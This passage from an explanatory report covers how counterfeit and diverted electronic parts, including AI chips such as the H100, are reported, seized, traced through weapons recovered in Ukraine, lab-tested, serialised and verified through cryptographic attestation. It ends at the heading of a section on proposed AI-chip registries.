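A private database, ERAI, received more than 4,000 reports of suspect electronic parts from 2011 to 2015, over seven times as many as GIDEP received for parts of all kinds. The comparison is imperfect because ERAI also covers commercial electronics, and GAO didn't check its data. ERAI and government officials attributed much of the difference to anonymity. Contractors who report to GIDEP worry that the supplier will sue them if the part turns out to be genuine. The law protects those who made a reasonable effort to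 check, but the contractors disagreed about whether this protection was enough. In late 2010, GIDEP tried an amnesty that let members leave out the supplier's name. More reports came in, but users found them hard to act on because they often needed the name to identify the parts in their own stock.

Organisations also required different amounts of evidence before reporting a suspected counterfeit. One contractor reported a part as soon as it had any indication of counterfeiting. A navy centre at Crane, Indiana, gave each test result points based on the test's reliability, and reported parts whose total passed a threshold. This usually took a week to a month. The Defense Logistics Agency first reported such parts only as failing to meet requirements, and waited for a criminal investigation before calling them counterfeit. An investigation could take five to seven years, by which time other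 buyers could have installed many more parts from the same source.

Secrecy made this worse. Government agencies restricted 29 of their 43 reports to government users, even though companies accounted for 96 percent of downloads of suspect-counterfeit reports. Criminal investigators told GAO that good reasons for secrecy, such as an undercover investigation, were uncommon. GAO found no departmental guidance on when to restrict a report.

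### What the department fixed

GAO made four recommendations, and its tracking page now lists all of them as implemented. The contract management agency gave contractors clearer criteria for their detection systems in December 2016. The other three recommendations, on oversight, evidence and access, were not implemented until August 2022.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5200.49* (2022) addresses these three problems. It creates a steering committee to check whether each part of the department is reporting, and a working group to collect the evidence. When inspection or testing gives staff reason to suspect a counterfeit, they should prepare a report and submit it within 60 days. They must also report once the undercover part of an investigation ends, so they can no longer wait for a conviction. Reports of suspect counterfeits go to all members, although officials can still limit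 a separate type of notice to government users.

GAO's "implemented" means that the department issued the guidance, which is weaker evidence than a change in what people report. GIDEP received about 105 suspect-counterfeit reports a year in the period GAO studied, whereas Olness's chart for 2019 to mid-2024 shows no more than 45 in any year. Contractors may be buying more carefully and finding fewer fakes, as some told GAO in 2016. But reports would also fall if contractors had become less willing to file them, and GIDEP's data don't show which explanation is right.

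Before November 2023, users of the database had to email their parts lists, and the system found only exact matches. It can now find part numbers that contain or start with a given sequence, which helps when suppliers write the same number in slightly different ways.

The government has also extended the duty to report beyond defence. Taft's *Reporting Nonconforming Items* explains that a later rule covers federal contractors that supply electronic parts, or critical items for uses such as air traffic control and the power grid. The rule leaves out many purchases of ordinary commercial products, which can also be counterfeit.

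### Seizing fakes at the border

Customs officers can intercept counterfeits before they reach contractors. They can't open every parcel, so they select shipments using information such as the sender, the recipient and the declared contents. They may also ask the trademark owner whether a product is genuine. The case of Onur Aksoy shows that this can work well but may achieve little on its own.

Aksoy, who lived in Florida, sold counterfeit Cisco network equipment. According to the US Justice Department, suppliers in China and Hong Kong altered older or discarded devices to look like new and more expensive models. They sometimes added components to get around Cisco's checks on software licences and hardware. Aksoy sold the devices through at least 19 companies and about 25 storefronts on Amazon and eBay. The business took in more than $100 million.

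Between 2014 and 2022, US customs seized about 180 shipments bound for Aksoy's companies. The suppliers responded by splitting deliveries into smaller parcels and sending them on different days, and Aksoy used false delivery addresses in Ohio. He also submitted customs paperwork under the name "Dave Durden". Cisco sent him seven letters between 2014 and 2019 demanding that he stop. He answered at least two with forged documents, sent through his lawyer.

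In July 2021 federal agents searched Aksoy's warehouse and found 1,156 counterfeit devices with a retail value of more than $7 million. He pleaded guilty in June 2023. In May 2024 a court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison and ordered him to pay Cisco $100 million. By then his devices had reached hospitals, schools and the US military, which used some of them in systems that supported fighter aircraft and other combat operations.

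The seizures show that customs could recognise the fakes. But each seizure removed only one shipment, and the business was profitable enough to absorb the losses. Seven years passed between the first seizures and the search of the warehouse. Customs, Cisco and the buyers each had part of the evidence, and the many company names made it harder to see that all of the evidence led to one man. Repeated seizures are probably more useful as a reason to investigate the recipient than as a way to stop the goods.

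Stricter rules for buyers would address the same problem. The *SAFE Supply Chains Act*, a bill that Senators Cornyn and Peters introduced in the U.S. Senate in April 2025, would require the defence department to use IT products from original manufacturers or authorised resellers. An official following that rule would not have bought from an unauthorised Amazon storefront, even if the packaging looked genuine.

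Border inspection is less effective against diversion because the goods are authentic. The officer would need to know about the buyer, but the papers may name a pass-through company that buys in its own name for a hidden customer.

### Tracing components back from a weapon

Another method is to trace parts back from where they end up. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, investigators have taken apart missiles and drones recovered there to try to find out how foreign electronics reached them. The investigators include Ukrainian authorities; Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones; and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London.

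Investigators begin by photographing the markings on each component, which usually give the manufacturer, the part number and a code for the production date or batch. They then ask the manufacturer whether the markings are genuine and which distributor received the batch. The distributor may be able to name its customer, who may be able to name the next one. The trace continues until a company refuses to answer, no longer exists or kept no records.

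The trace often ends early. Most of these components are cheap, mass-produced chips that carry a batch code but no individual serial number. If the manufacturer divided a batch among several distributors, investigators can't tell from the chip which route it took. Some weapon makers also grind off the markings. Brokers may have bought the chips from each other several times, or removed them from old equipment.

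Even an incomplete trace can be informative, because the date codes on components show when they were made whether or not any distributor answers investigators' questions. In January 2024 Conflict Armament Research examined a North Korean ballistic missile that had landed in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv. It documented more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three-quarters of them linked to companies headquartered in the United States. It concluded from the components' production dates that the missile could not have been assembled before March 2023. North Korea had therefore obtained recent foreign electronics, built them into a missile and got it to Russian forces within about ten months, despite years of sanctions.

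Other counts are larger but measure different things. RUSI's *Silicon Lifeline* (2022) found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian military systems, and most of the components came from American companies. In October 2025 President Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles in a single Russian attack had contained 102,785 foreign-made components, nearly all of them in the drones. That figure must be an estimate, since nobody could have recovered and dismantled them all. Presumably it was calculated by multiplying the number of foreign parts in each type of weapon by the number launched. RUSI counted kinds of part and Zelensky counted individual parts, so the two figures can't show whether Russia's supply has grown.

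An American chip in a Russian missile doesn't prove that the chip's manufacturer broke the law. Many of these chips are ordinary commercial products also used in cars and household appliances. The manufacturer may have sold them legally to a distributor years before and then lost track of them. Chips recovered from missiles are better evidence of which products Russia needs than of who supplied them.

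Trade records can help identify the suppliers. For a later study of Russia's Orlan-10 drone, RUSI worked with the news agency Reuters and the Russian outlet iStories. They used Russian customs records to find companies importing electronics for the drone's manufacturer, which let them start with the importer instead of the chip. The method depends on having the records and on importers declaring their goods with some accuracy.

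To help decide where to look, the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom maintain a common list of the products Russia most needs for its weapons, based partly on components recovered in Ukraine. The February 2024 version had 50 customs codes. Banks, exporters and customs officers can use the list to pick out suspicious orders, such as a new company in a third country suddenly buying large quantities of a listed product. This is much cheaper than inspecting everything, but smugglers can also read the list and declare their goods under a different code.

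This kind of tracing works only after a part has reached its forbidden user and someone else has recovered it. Diverted AI chips are easier to trace in one respect, because the servers that contain them have individual serial numbers. But those servers sit in private data centres, so investigators usually have to find a server before they can read its number.

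## What can examining a part establish?

A buyer who can't trace a part to its manufacturer can send it to a laboratory for testing. For electronics, the main standard for this work is AS6171, from the engineering society SAE International. According to the society's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016), testing cannot confirm that a part is authentic, because that would take an unbroken chain of custody back to the manufacturer. A laboratory can only find evidence of counterfeiting or fail to find it. Under PJLabs' *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for auditing laboratories, the report on a batch that passes therefore states that the parts passed the required tests and that those tests produced no evidence of counterfeiting.

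### The test sequence

Laboratories start with the cheapest and easiest effective tests and work up to the costlier ones. They usually test a sample. If they find one suspect part, they stop, and the customer decides whether to pay for more testing or reject the batch. *Counterfeit Parts Prevention Strategies Guide* (Meshel, 2014) recommended the sample sizes below to contractors on US space programmes.

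| Test | What it can catch | What it misses | Parts tested | Destroys the part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Used or relabelled parts with sanding marks, wrong logos or damaged pins | Good imitations, and anything wrong inside the package | All | No |
| Solvents and scraping | Relabelled parts with new ink or a coating over the old marking | Parts that still have their original marking | 3 | Yes |
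| X-ray | Empty packages and parts with the wrong internal structure | Used or rejected parts with the right structure | All | No |
| X-ray fluorescence | Used or relabelled parts whose pins have the wrong metal finish | Parts with the right finish | 3 | No |
| Electrical tests | Rejected, damaged or lower-grade parts | Used parts that still work, and dormant tampering | Usually all | No |
| Opening the package | Clones, and relabelled parts with the wrong silicon | Used and overproduced parts with the right silicon | 3 per date code | Yes |

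Visual inspection works because it is hard to relabel a part without leaving traces. A dealer typically sands off the old marking, hides the scratches under a black coating and prints a new marking on top. An inspector using a microscope may see fine scratches, leftover ink or a change in texture. A strong solvent or a blade can remove the coating. The ordinary solvent test doesn't work on laser-engraved markings, which have no ink to dissolve.

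X-rays pass through a chip's plastic package and show the metal frame, the connecting wires and the outline of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. In X-ray fluorescence, the rays make the atoms in the pins' plating give off X-rays of their own, whose energies identify the metals. If the plating should be tin-lead but is pure tin, someone may have replated the pins.

In electrical tests, the laboratory checks whether the part behaves as its data sheet specifies at room temperature and at its highest and lowest rated temperatures. A commercial chip with a military label may work at room temperature but fail in the cold. These tests are much worse at finding deliberate tampering, because a saboteur can design a change that stays dormant until a rare event triggers it. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) tried to find such changes in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection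 for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* by measuring how much power a simple processor draws while it runs a standard program. Their software learned the normal pattern and flagged departures from it. The researchers propose this as a quick way to choose which chips need a more thorough examination.

Opening the package usually gives the strongest evidence. The laboratory removes the plastic with acid or plasma and photographs the die under a microscope. The die often carries the manufacturer's logo, and its layout is very hard to imitate. Analysts opened a Huawei processor this way to find out who had made the silicon. An empty package or a completely different die can be enough on its own to show that a part is not genuine, whereas most other findings only add to the suspicion. However, Thummala and colleagues estimate that the most thorough forensic methods take days to weeks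 per device.

*CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026) reported in April that SAE was updating all of its AS6171 standard, adding coverage of tampering and of complete assemblies such as circuit boards. The update should make the standard more useful for AI chips, which most buyers receive already mounted on a board or in a server.

### Comparing with a reference part

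An inspector can't tell that a logo is wrong or a die is too large without knowing what the genuine part looks like. Laboratories therefore prefer to compare a suspect part with a reference part, preferably from the manufacturer or an authorised distributor. Photographs and X-rays from earlier purchases can substitute for a reference part, and some manufacturers will comment on pictures of a suspect part.

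Inspectors need to compare a suspect part with a closely matching genuine one. Mehraban, Azmeen-ur-Rahman and Hu (2025), in *WIP*, investigated fake amplifier chips found in student laboratory kits at Oklahoma State University. Staff had been unable to recognise the fakes by eye for four years. Under a microscope, the imitation Texas Instruments logos were obviously different from the real one. But Texas Instruments uses different logos on different products, so an inspector who used the wrong genuine chip for comparison could have rejected a good part.

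For an obsolete part, there may be no reference. The laboratory can use the data sheet instead, which gives limits for properties such as speed and current but doesn't show the die. If that isn't enough, it can check whether the parts in the batch match one another. The result is weak evidence either way, because a counterfeiter can relabel a thousand identical chips, and an honest manufacturer may change its plastic or metal frame from one year to the next.

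*Parasitic Circus* (2024) proposes checking a circuit board without a reference part, by comparing its measured electrical behaviour with a computer simulation of the design. The researchers had no counterfeit components, so they simulated those too, changing one electrical property by a factor of about ten. The method detected the change, but a good counterfeit would probably differ from the original by much less.

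### A case that testing couldn't settle

Goetz and Varma describe an investigation at their company, Northrop Grumman, that began when two circuit boards for an antenna failed a test. The engineers traced the fault to a memory chip that couldn't store data at certain addresses at full speed. The company had bought the chip from an approved broker because the manufacturer's distributors had none. Its receiving inspectors had accepted the delivery based on a certificate that the chips met the military specification.

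The engineers compared 15 more of the broker's chips with one authentic chip from an authorised distributor, and found many differences:

- Under the microscope, the pins on the broker's chips were 12 thousandths of an inch wide instead of 14.5.
- X-rays showed two kinds of metal frame. The chips in one of the broker's deliveries had the same frame as the authentic chip, but those delivered three months later had another.
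- An acoustic microscope, which forms images from sound waves, showed that the plastic was coming away from the second kind of frame. Moisture could collect in the gap and cause a short circuit.
- When the engineers opened the packages, they found two different dies.
- The laser marking was rough and had glass beads in it. Infrared spectroscopy, which identifies materials by the light they absorb, suggested a second material on the surface, possibly a coating over an old marking.

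Many of these findings had possible innocent explanations. Manufacturers sometimes move a product to a smaller die. Some of the defects could have come from dipping the pins in solder, which the antenna programme required for any part stored for more than three years. When an outside laboratory repeated the electrical tests, few of the chips failed. The engineers also had only one authentic chip for comparison, so they couldn't see how much genuine chips vary.

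The manufacturer's records were more informative than most of the tests. The manufacturer had no record of the lot number on the broker's chips. It had made both kinds of die, one in 1999 and the other in 2001, but chips with the larger die should have had a different part number. So the silicon was apparently genuine, and the labels on at least some of the chips were false.

Northrop Grumman's review board concluded that some of the broker's chips were probably fine, so testing a few from each delivery could easily miss the bad ones. The board couldn't determine whether someone had pulled the others from old equipment or repackaged them, but the tests still gave the company good reason to reject the chips. It scrapped them because the application needed high reliability, and reported them as suspect. The US Justice Department later brought a case against the broker.

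### Automated inspection

Human inspection is slow and partly subjective, so researchers are trying to automate it. In *FedEDAuth*, Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise counterfeit chips in photographs. They aimed to let several companies train a shared detector without showing each other their photographs, and much of the study is about excluding participants who sabotage the training.

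The dataset had 6,387 photographs of chips. The researchers left 3,387 unchanged as authentic examples and turned the other 3,000 into "counterfeits" by digitally adding scratches, smudges, fading and similar flaws. They kept 15 percent of the photographs for the final test. The network flagged 95.1 percent of the altered photographs, and 93.3 percent of the photographs it flagged had been altered.

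These results are weak evidence of how the network would perform on real counterfeits, because it learned to detect flaws that the researchers had drawn, in pictures only 64 pixels wide. It might miss a counterfeit if a skilful relabeller left no such flaws, and it might flag a genuine chip that was scratched in storage.

The underlying problem is a shortage of known counterfeits for training the software. One solution is to train it only on authentic parts and treat anything unusual as suspect, as Thummala and colleagues did with their power measurements. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) used this approach to identify the origin of memory chips, on the grounds that fakes come from too many sources for any collection to represent them all. But such software still needs authentic parts, and it may flag a genuine chip from a production run not represented in its training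 data.

Mehraban and colleagues measured the current drawn by 21 chips, eight of which were actual counterfeits. The genuine chips averaged 1.89 milliamps per amplifier and the counterfeits 0.42, a gap so wide that the researchers calculated an error rate of a few in a million. But when students used the test the following term, some counterfeits passed it and then failed in the circuit, probably because they came from different batches. The calculated error rate was valid only for counterfeits like the eight the researchers had measured.

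### What a failed test means

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if counterfeits are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of a buyer's parts are fake, and that a test catches 95 percent of fakes but also flags 2 percent of genuine parts. Out of 10,000 parts:

- 100 are fake, and the test flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 are genuine, and the test flags 198 of them.

The buyer has 293 flagged parts, of which only 95, or about 32 percent, are fake. If half of the parts were fake, as might happen with a bad broker, about 98 percent of those flagged by the same test would be fake. The likelihood that a part that fails the test is fake therefore depends heavily on where the part came from.

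The same reasoning applies to the neural network that Lodge and colleagues trained. About half of their pictures showed altered chips, which is why so many of the network's alarms were correct. Their figures imply that it wrongly flagged 6 or 7 percent of the authentic chips. With the same error rates in a warehouse where 1 percent of parts were fake, only about 13 percent of its alarms would be correct.

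A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the example above, a second test with the same accuracy would leave about 90 fakes and only four genuine parts under suspicion. But mistakes are often related. A genuine chip that has been dipped in solder may look wrong under the microscope and also have the wrong metal finish on its pins. This is a good reason to ask the manufacturer about a suspect part as well as running another laboratory test, since a lot number in a database doesn't depend on how anyone has treated the chip.

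### How many parts to test

A buyer with a large batch has to decide how many parts to examine. If 5 percent of the batch is fake, the chance that 45 randomly chosen parts are all genuine is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10 percent, so a sample of 45 has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one fake. *LTPD*, a sampling table based on US military specifications, also gives a sample size of 45. To have the same chance of finding a fake when only 1 percent of the batch is fake, the buyer would need to test 231 parts.

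This is a problem for the most informative test, which is opening the part. Meshel recommends opening three parts from each date code. If 5 percent of the parts with that code are fake, there is only a 14 percent chance that at least one of the three will be fake. Three parts are enough to expose a batch that is entirely fake, but probably not one in which a dealer has mixed a few fakes with genuine stock, as may have happened at Northrop Grumman.

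The calculation also assumes that the test recognises every fake in the sample and that the sample is random. A dealer who expects an inspection can put genuine parts at the start of the reel, so laboratories should also sample the middle and end.

Destructive sampling is rarely affordable for AI chips. In the Malaysian case described earlier, the buyer paid about $50,000 for each H100, so opening 45 would destroy more than $2 million worth of chips. But a chip this complex is very hard to imitate, and the buyer can test every unit by running demanding software on it. A slower chip with a false label should fail this test quickly, though a used H100 might not.

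### Marks that identify a part

Ordinary examination is often inconclusive, so engineers have tried to give parts features that are easier to check. Some are marks added to the part, and others come from how the chip was made.

**DNA ink.** In 2012 the Defense Logistics Agency began requiring suppliers of certain microchips to mark them with ink containing plant DNA. A laboratory can swab the mark and check for the right sequence, which a forger would struggle to copy. However, the mark only identifies whoever applied it. A distributor that had unknowingly bought a counterfeit would put genuine ink on it. Suppliers complained about the cost, and the agency later took over the marking at its own centre in Columbus, Ohio. DNA ink never became routine on commercial chips.

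Purdue University's *Purdue deep-learning innovation secures semiconductors against counterfeit chips* describes a more recent idea, in which software checks a random pattern of gold nanoparticles on the chip for signs of tampering. The pattern is hard to reproduce, but someone has to photograph it at the factory and keep the picture. Purdue has applied for a patent.

**SHIELD.** DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, launched this programme in 2014 to develop a chiplet about a tenth of a millimetre across that would cost less than a cent. A manufacturer would put it inside the package of an ordinary chip, without connecting the two electrically. An inspector would power the chiplet with a handheld probe and send it a challenge, which it would answer using a secret key. Its sensors would change permanently if someone heated the package or exposed the chiplet to light while trying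 to remove it. This would have made it practical to check every part in a batch. But manufacturers would have had to change their packaging and maintain the database of keys, while much of the benefit would have gone to buyers of old parts years later. The programme has ended, and the chiplet has not become a standard component.

**Sensors that detect earlier use.** Transistors get slightly slower as they age, and a ring oscillator can measure the change. It is a loop of an odd number of inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so its signal keeps switching. The switching slows as the transistors age. If the chip has a second oscillator that stays off during normal use, an inspector can compare the two. *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (2024) reviews work on these sensors in FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure, so they can add the sensor after buying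 the chip. One group it cites used the sensors to look for recycled FPGAs but tested only 12 chips, all artificially aged. Another trial lasted just seven days. The method remains mainly a research topic, and it can't help with the millions of older chips that have no sensor.

**Physical unclonable functions.** No two chips are exactly alike, even when they come from the same wafer. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, turns these tiny differences into a fingerprint. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) uses a design that takes the fingerprint from memory cells, each of which settles as either 0 or 1 when the chip starts up. Slight variations in the silicon push each cell toward one value. The pattern differs between chips but is nearly the same each time a given chip starts, and software can correct the few cells that change.

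PUFs have been the most successful of these ideas. Several manufacturers sell chips that contain them, mostly to generate device keys. Although PUF stands for "physically unclonable function", researchers have copied or predicted the output of some designs. A more practical limitation is that an inspector can check a chip's fingerprint only if the factory recorded it before the chip left. A recycled chip also keeps its fingerprint, so a match proves which chip it is but not that it is new.

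### Traces of earlier owners

Used parts occasionally carry direct evidence of their past. For *In Search of Lost Data* (2025), analysts opened USB drives and tried to recover data from the memory chips inside. Some drives contained data from earlier use, and most of those drives came from a few suppliers. Some chips also had stamps that suggested reuse. Recovered files could in principle identify a previous owner, which an X-ray could not.

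This kind of evidence is rare, and a careful seller can erase it. It would also be hard to find on an AI chip, whose main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The surrounding server's storage drives and maintenance logs might contain more, but a smuggler can wipe or replace them. Dust, corrosion and worn connectors may still show that a server has been running for some time.

Examining a part can therefore establish much about what it is, and sometimes whether anyone has used it, but almost never who owned it or where it went. To trace its owners and movements, an inspector needs a record of that particular unit, made by someone who knew where it was at the time.

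## Can a record be tied to one particular object?

An accurate record can't verify the origin or whereabouts of a genuine part unless the record is about that particular part. Suppose a distributor sells an H100 to a data centre in Malaysia, and the operator sends the chip to Shenzhen and borrows another H100 for an inspection. The operator shows the inspector the borrowed chip and a truthful record of the original sale. Testing the chip and calling the distributor won't reveal the swap, because the chip works and the sale took place.

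The inspector needs something that links the record to one chip and is hard to transfer to another. The usual links, from weakest to strongest, are a printed label, a serial number stored in the device, and a device key, which is a secret cryptographic key held inside the chip.

### Labels, stored numbers and keys

A label is cheap, and an inspector can read it without switching the machine on. But it identifies only the surface it is stuck to, and someone can peel it off or print another. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that people moved labels between machines. Labels that tear when removed are harder to move, but even an untouched label on a server doesn't show whether the original GPUs (the AI chips) are still inside.

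A serial number is harder to transfer when the manufacturer writes it into the device's memory or burns it into fuses, tiny links that the factory can change only once. Software can read the numbers of thousands of devices over a network. But the number isn't secret, so anyone who has read it can make another device report the same number, or alter the software that passes it to the inspector.

An inspector can check a chip that has a device key by sending it a challenge, to which it can respond correctly only by using the key. The response doesn't reveal the key, and a recording of it can't be reused because the next challenge will be different. An impostor would have to extract the key or get the real chip to produce the response.

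These links may also identify different objects. The label usually identifies the server's case, the stored number may identify a circuit board, and the key identifies the chip. If a technician replaces a faulty GPU, the label stays the same but the key changes. A good record therefore lists all three, and someone has to update it after every repair.

### Giving every unit its own number

Most of the parts in the AOG fraud had no serial numbers. Serialisation gives every unit its own number, which anyone holding the unit can look up in a registry that records each unit's owner and location. The manufacturer enters the number before shipping. Later holders check it and record each transfer, and the last holder marks the unit as used up or destroyed.

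A number that isn't in the registry is probably invented, and one that appears twice suggests a copy. Suppose a counterfeiter copies the number from a genuine server in Warsaw onto a fake that goes to Singapore. Each buyer sees a valid number, but the registry shows one server in two places. Someone will have to examine both servers to find the fake, because if the buyer in Singapore registers first, the registry will flag the genuine one.

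The method also depends on what share of units holders check. If each unit has a probability *q* of being checked, independently of the others, the chance of checking both the original and a single copy is *q*². When holders check half of all units, they catch only a quarter of such pairs. A counterfeiter who puts the same number on many units is much easier to catch. If 100 units carry the same number and holders check only 10 percent of all units, the chance that they check at least two of the 100 is over 99.9 percent. Careful counterfeiters would therefore use each stolen number once, or guess valid numbers that nobody has checked yet. Choosing the numbers at random from a very large range makes guessing impractical.

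The European medicines verification system works this way. Since February 2019, manufacturers have had to put a unique code on each pack of most prescription medicines and upload it to a shared system, and pharmacies scan the code before dispensing the pack. According to Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*, the system operates in 31 countries, and its more than 145,000 connected users carry out about 14 billion transactions a year. At first, about 3 percent of scans produced false alerts, which *Track & Trace* attributed to causes such as missing uploads, incorrect data and badly configured scanners. RAPS, a society for specialists in medical regulation, reported that the system's operators wanted pharmacies to keep dispensing the affected packs because withholding them might cause shortages of up to 2,000 products. The operators said false alerts had to fall at least 100-fold, which would mean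 0.03 percent or less. By December 2025 the overall alert rate was 0.08 percent, and FiMVO (2026), which runs the Finnish part of the system, reported about 0.01 percent for the year. If the 0.08 percent rate applies to all 14 billion transactions, there are still about 11 million alerts a year, far more than anyone could investigate as possible crimes.

### How a GPU proves its identity

Attestation is a signed answer from a chip that proves its identity and the state of its software. Nvidia introduced it for data-centre GPUs mainly to protect customers who process secret data on someone else's machines. The customer can check that the GPU is genuine, and running approved firmware, before sending it anything. An inspector could use the same procedure to check a chip against a registry. On an H100 it works as follows:

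1. **The factory installs a key.** It burns a private key, different for every chip, into the chip's fuses. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that only one security processor inside the GPU has access to this key.
2. **Nvidia certifies the key.** It keeps the matching public key and issues a certificate for it. Further certificates vouch for the key that signed this one, ending with Nvidia's root certificate, of which the verifier already has a copy.
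3. **The verifier sends a fresh random number.** The verifier is software that may belong to a customer, an inspector or an outside service.
4. **The chip signs a report.** The report includes the random number and up to 64 measurements, which are fingerprints of the chip's firmware and settings. The chip signs it with a second key, derived from its permanent secret and its firmware, and certifies that second key with the permanent one.
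5. **The verifier checks the answer.** It confirms the signature and the random number, and follows the chain of five certificates up to its own copy of the root. It also asks Nvidia whether any of the certificates has been revoked, and compares the measurements with those of approved firmware.

Nvidia's software checks the device's certificates and requests the report. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that gives the current status of a device's certificate. Revoking a certificate warns anyone who checks it not to rely on it, but doesn't switch the chip off.

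The random number prevents an operator from recording a valid answer, selling the chip and replaying the answer to the next inspector. With a 256-bit number, the chance that a verifier will ever repeat one is negligible. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* includes the number in the attestation result, so the inspector can confirm that the result answers this particular request.

The signature relies on a calculation that is easy in one direction only. Nvidia uses a 384-bit elliptic curve for the H100's identity key. The private key is a very large number *d*, and the public key *Q* is the point found by adding together *d* copies of a fixed point *G* on the curve, written *Q* = *dG*. A computer can calculate *Q* from *d* almost at once, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer work out *d* from *Q* in any useful time. Nvidia can therefore publish *Q* without revealing *d*.

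### What attestation leaves open

A valid answer shows that a chip with the right key took part in the exchange, but not that the chip is in the rack the inspector is looking at. An operator who controls the connection could forward the question to a chip in another building. The inspector therefore needs to control the machine and its network connection, or combine attestation with a measurement of the chip's location. Like a PUF fingerprint, a device key can't show whether the chip is new.

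It is harder to know whether the key stays secret when the chip's owner is the adversary. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia's security design doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside. These attacks are difficult and likely to ruin the chip. A cloud customer can reasonably accept the risk of such an attack, since the cloud company has little reason to destroy expensive hardware to spy on one customer. A smuggler may have many chips and plenty of time, and could gain more from a successful attack.

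Even so, someone with the key from one chip could impersonate only that chip. Stealing a key that Nvidia uses to sign certificates would be much worse, because the thief could certify any number of false identities. Nvidia could revoke the affected certificates, but only after someone noticed the theft. A registry would help here, as it would with copied serial numbers, by showing one identity in use in two places.

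Attestation also leaves outsiders dependent on Nvidia. Most of the relevant firmware is closed, and Gu and colleagues found that this made the system hard to examine. Even Intel's verification service forwards the evidence from an Nvidia GPU to Nvidia's service, and issues no result if that service is unavailable. Verifiers can check the evidence locally, but their information about revoked certificates may then be out of date. This dependence matters little if the suspect is a reseller, but it would matter more if a regulator wanted to check Nvidia's own account of how many chips it had sold and to whom.

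### Which chips support it

Hopper, the H100's generation, was Nvidia's first with the hardware for this kind of attestation. The older A100 doesn't have it, so inspectors must rely on labels and stored numbers. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* cover several later chips, including the H20 and H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners and operators of its data-centre chips. The operator installs software that keeps an inventory of the GPUs and reports on their condition. Nvidia says the service can check the identity and firmware of its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, every day or on demand. It can monitor Hopper chips but not check their identity or firmware, even though they have device keys.

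AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, documents similar features. AMD's data sheet for the MI350 series describes an identity check that verifies a GPU is authentic. The newer MI455X has the same kind of identity and can also attest while running, according to AMD (2026). According to AMD's white paper on the chip, it also supports SPDM, an industry standard for the messages that devices exchange during attestation. Nvidia uses SPDM too, which should make it easier to build inspection tools that work with both companies' chips.

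| Chip | Documented support |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | No attestation of the H100's kind |
| Nvidia H100, H200, H20, H800 | Attestation in confidential computing mode, but not through Fleet Intelligence |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | Attestation in confidential computing mode and through Fleet Intelligence |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
| AMD MI350X, MI355X | Device identity and attestation |
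| AMD MI455X | Device identity and attestation, including while running |

The H100 supports attestation, but in its standard mode the confidential computing features are off, and an owner can run AI software without ever responding to a verifier. Someone holding a smuggled chip therefore loses nothing by skipping attestation. Attestation is useful against diversion mainly when someone has the right to require it for a particular chip and can act if it isn't provided.

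Other parts of a cluster can also identify themselves. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several of its network adapters and a switch chip that connects GPUs. An inspector could check whether this surrounding equipment matches the order, which would make it harder to use a few borrowed GPUs to make a data centre look full.

### Signed lists of components

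A buyer of an AI server may want to know whether all its parts, not just the GPUs, are the ones the server maker installed. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, has developed a document for this called a platform certificate. The server maker lists the components, with their manufacturers, models and serial numbers where available, and signs the list. The certificate also refers to a key in the server's TPM, a security chip usually on the main circuit board. This ties the list to one machine, so a dealer can't simply attach it to another.

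When the server arrives, the buyer's software checks the signature, tests whether the TPM holds the right key, and compares the installed parts with the list. If someone has replaced a GPU, the new GPU's serial number should not match the list. A company that makes a legitimate repair can issue another signed certificate recording the change.

Many of the parts on the maker's list can only report a stored number, which a substitute part could copy. Checking parts against the list is more reliable for GPUs and network adapters that have their own cryptographic keys. The list describes the server only as it was when the maker signed it, so an undocumented repair looks the same as a theft until someone investigates.

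Nvidia's switch trays, which link the GPUs in a rack, come with a TPM key in a Trusted Computing Group format. A certificate authority at the manufacturing facility certifies each tray's identity, so the chain of certificates can help show where the tray received its key.

### What a blockchain can add

A blockchain is a shared list of entries, grouped into blocks, in which each block contains a fingerprint of the one before. If someone changes an old entry, its block no longer matches the fingerprint in the next block, and the other participants' copies still show the original entry. This would help against a distributor that rewrites its sales records once an investigation begins.

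But a blockchain can't make a false entry true. Zamora could have entered his forged memos of shipment, and the blockchain would have preserved them. A rule that only Safran could record a sale by Safran would have stopped him, but Safran's digital signature would enforce that rule equally well in an ordinary database.

Blockchains suit cryptocurrencies because a coin exists only as an entry in the record, so whoever transfers the entry transfers the coin. An H100 chip exists outside the record, so its owner can ship it abroad without updating the blockchain, or transfer the entry and keep the chip.

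The best argument for a distributed ledger is that companies and governments may not trust any single body to run the database. But they can get much of the same protection if a central operator regularly publishes a fingerprint of the whole database, which would expose any later change. This would also avoid giving every participant a copy of its competitors' sales. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central, tamper-resistant database for AI chips.

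### Proposals for a registry of AI chips

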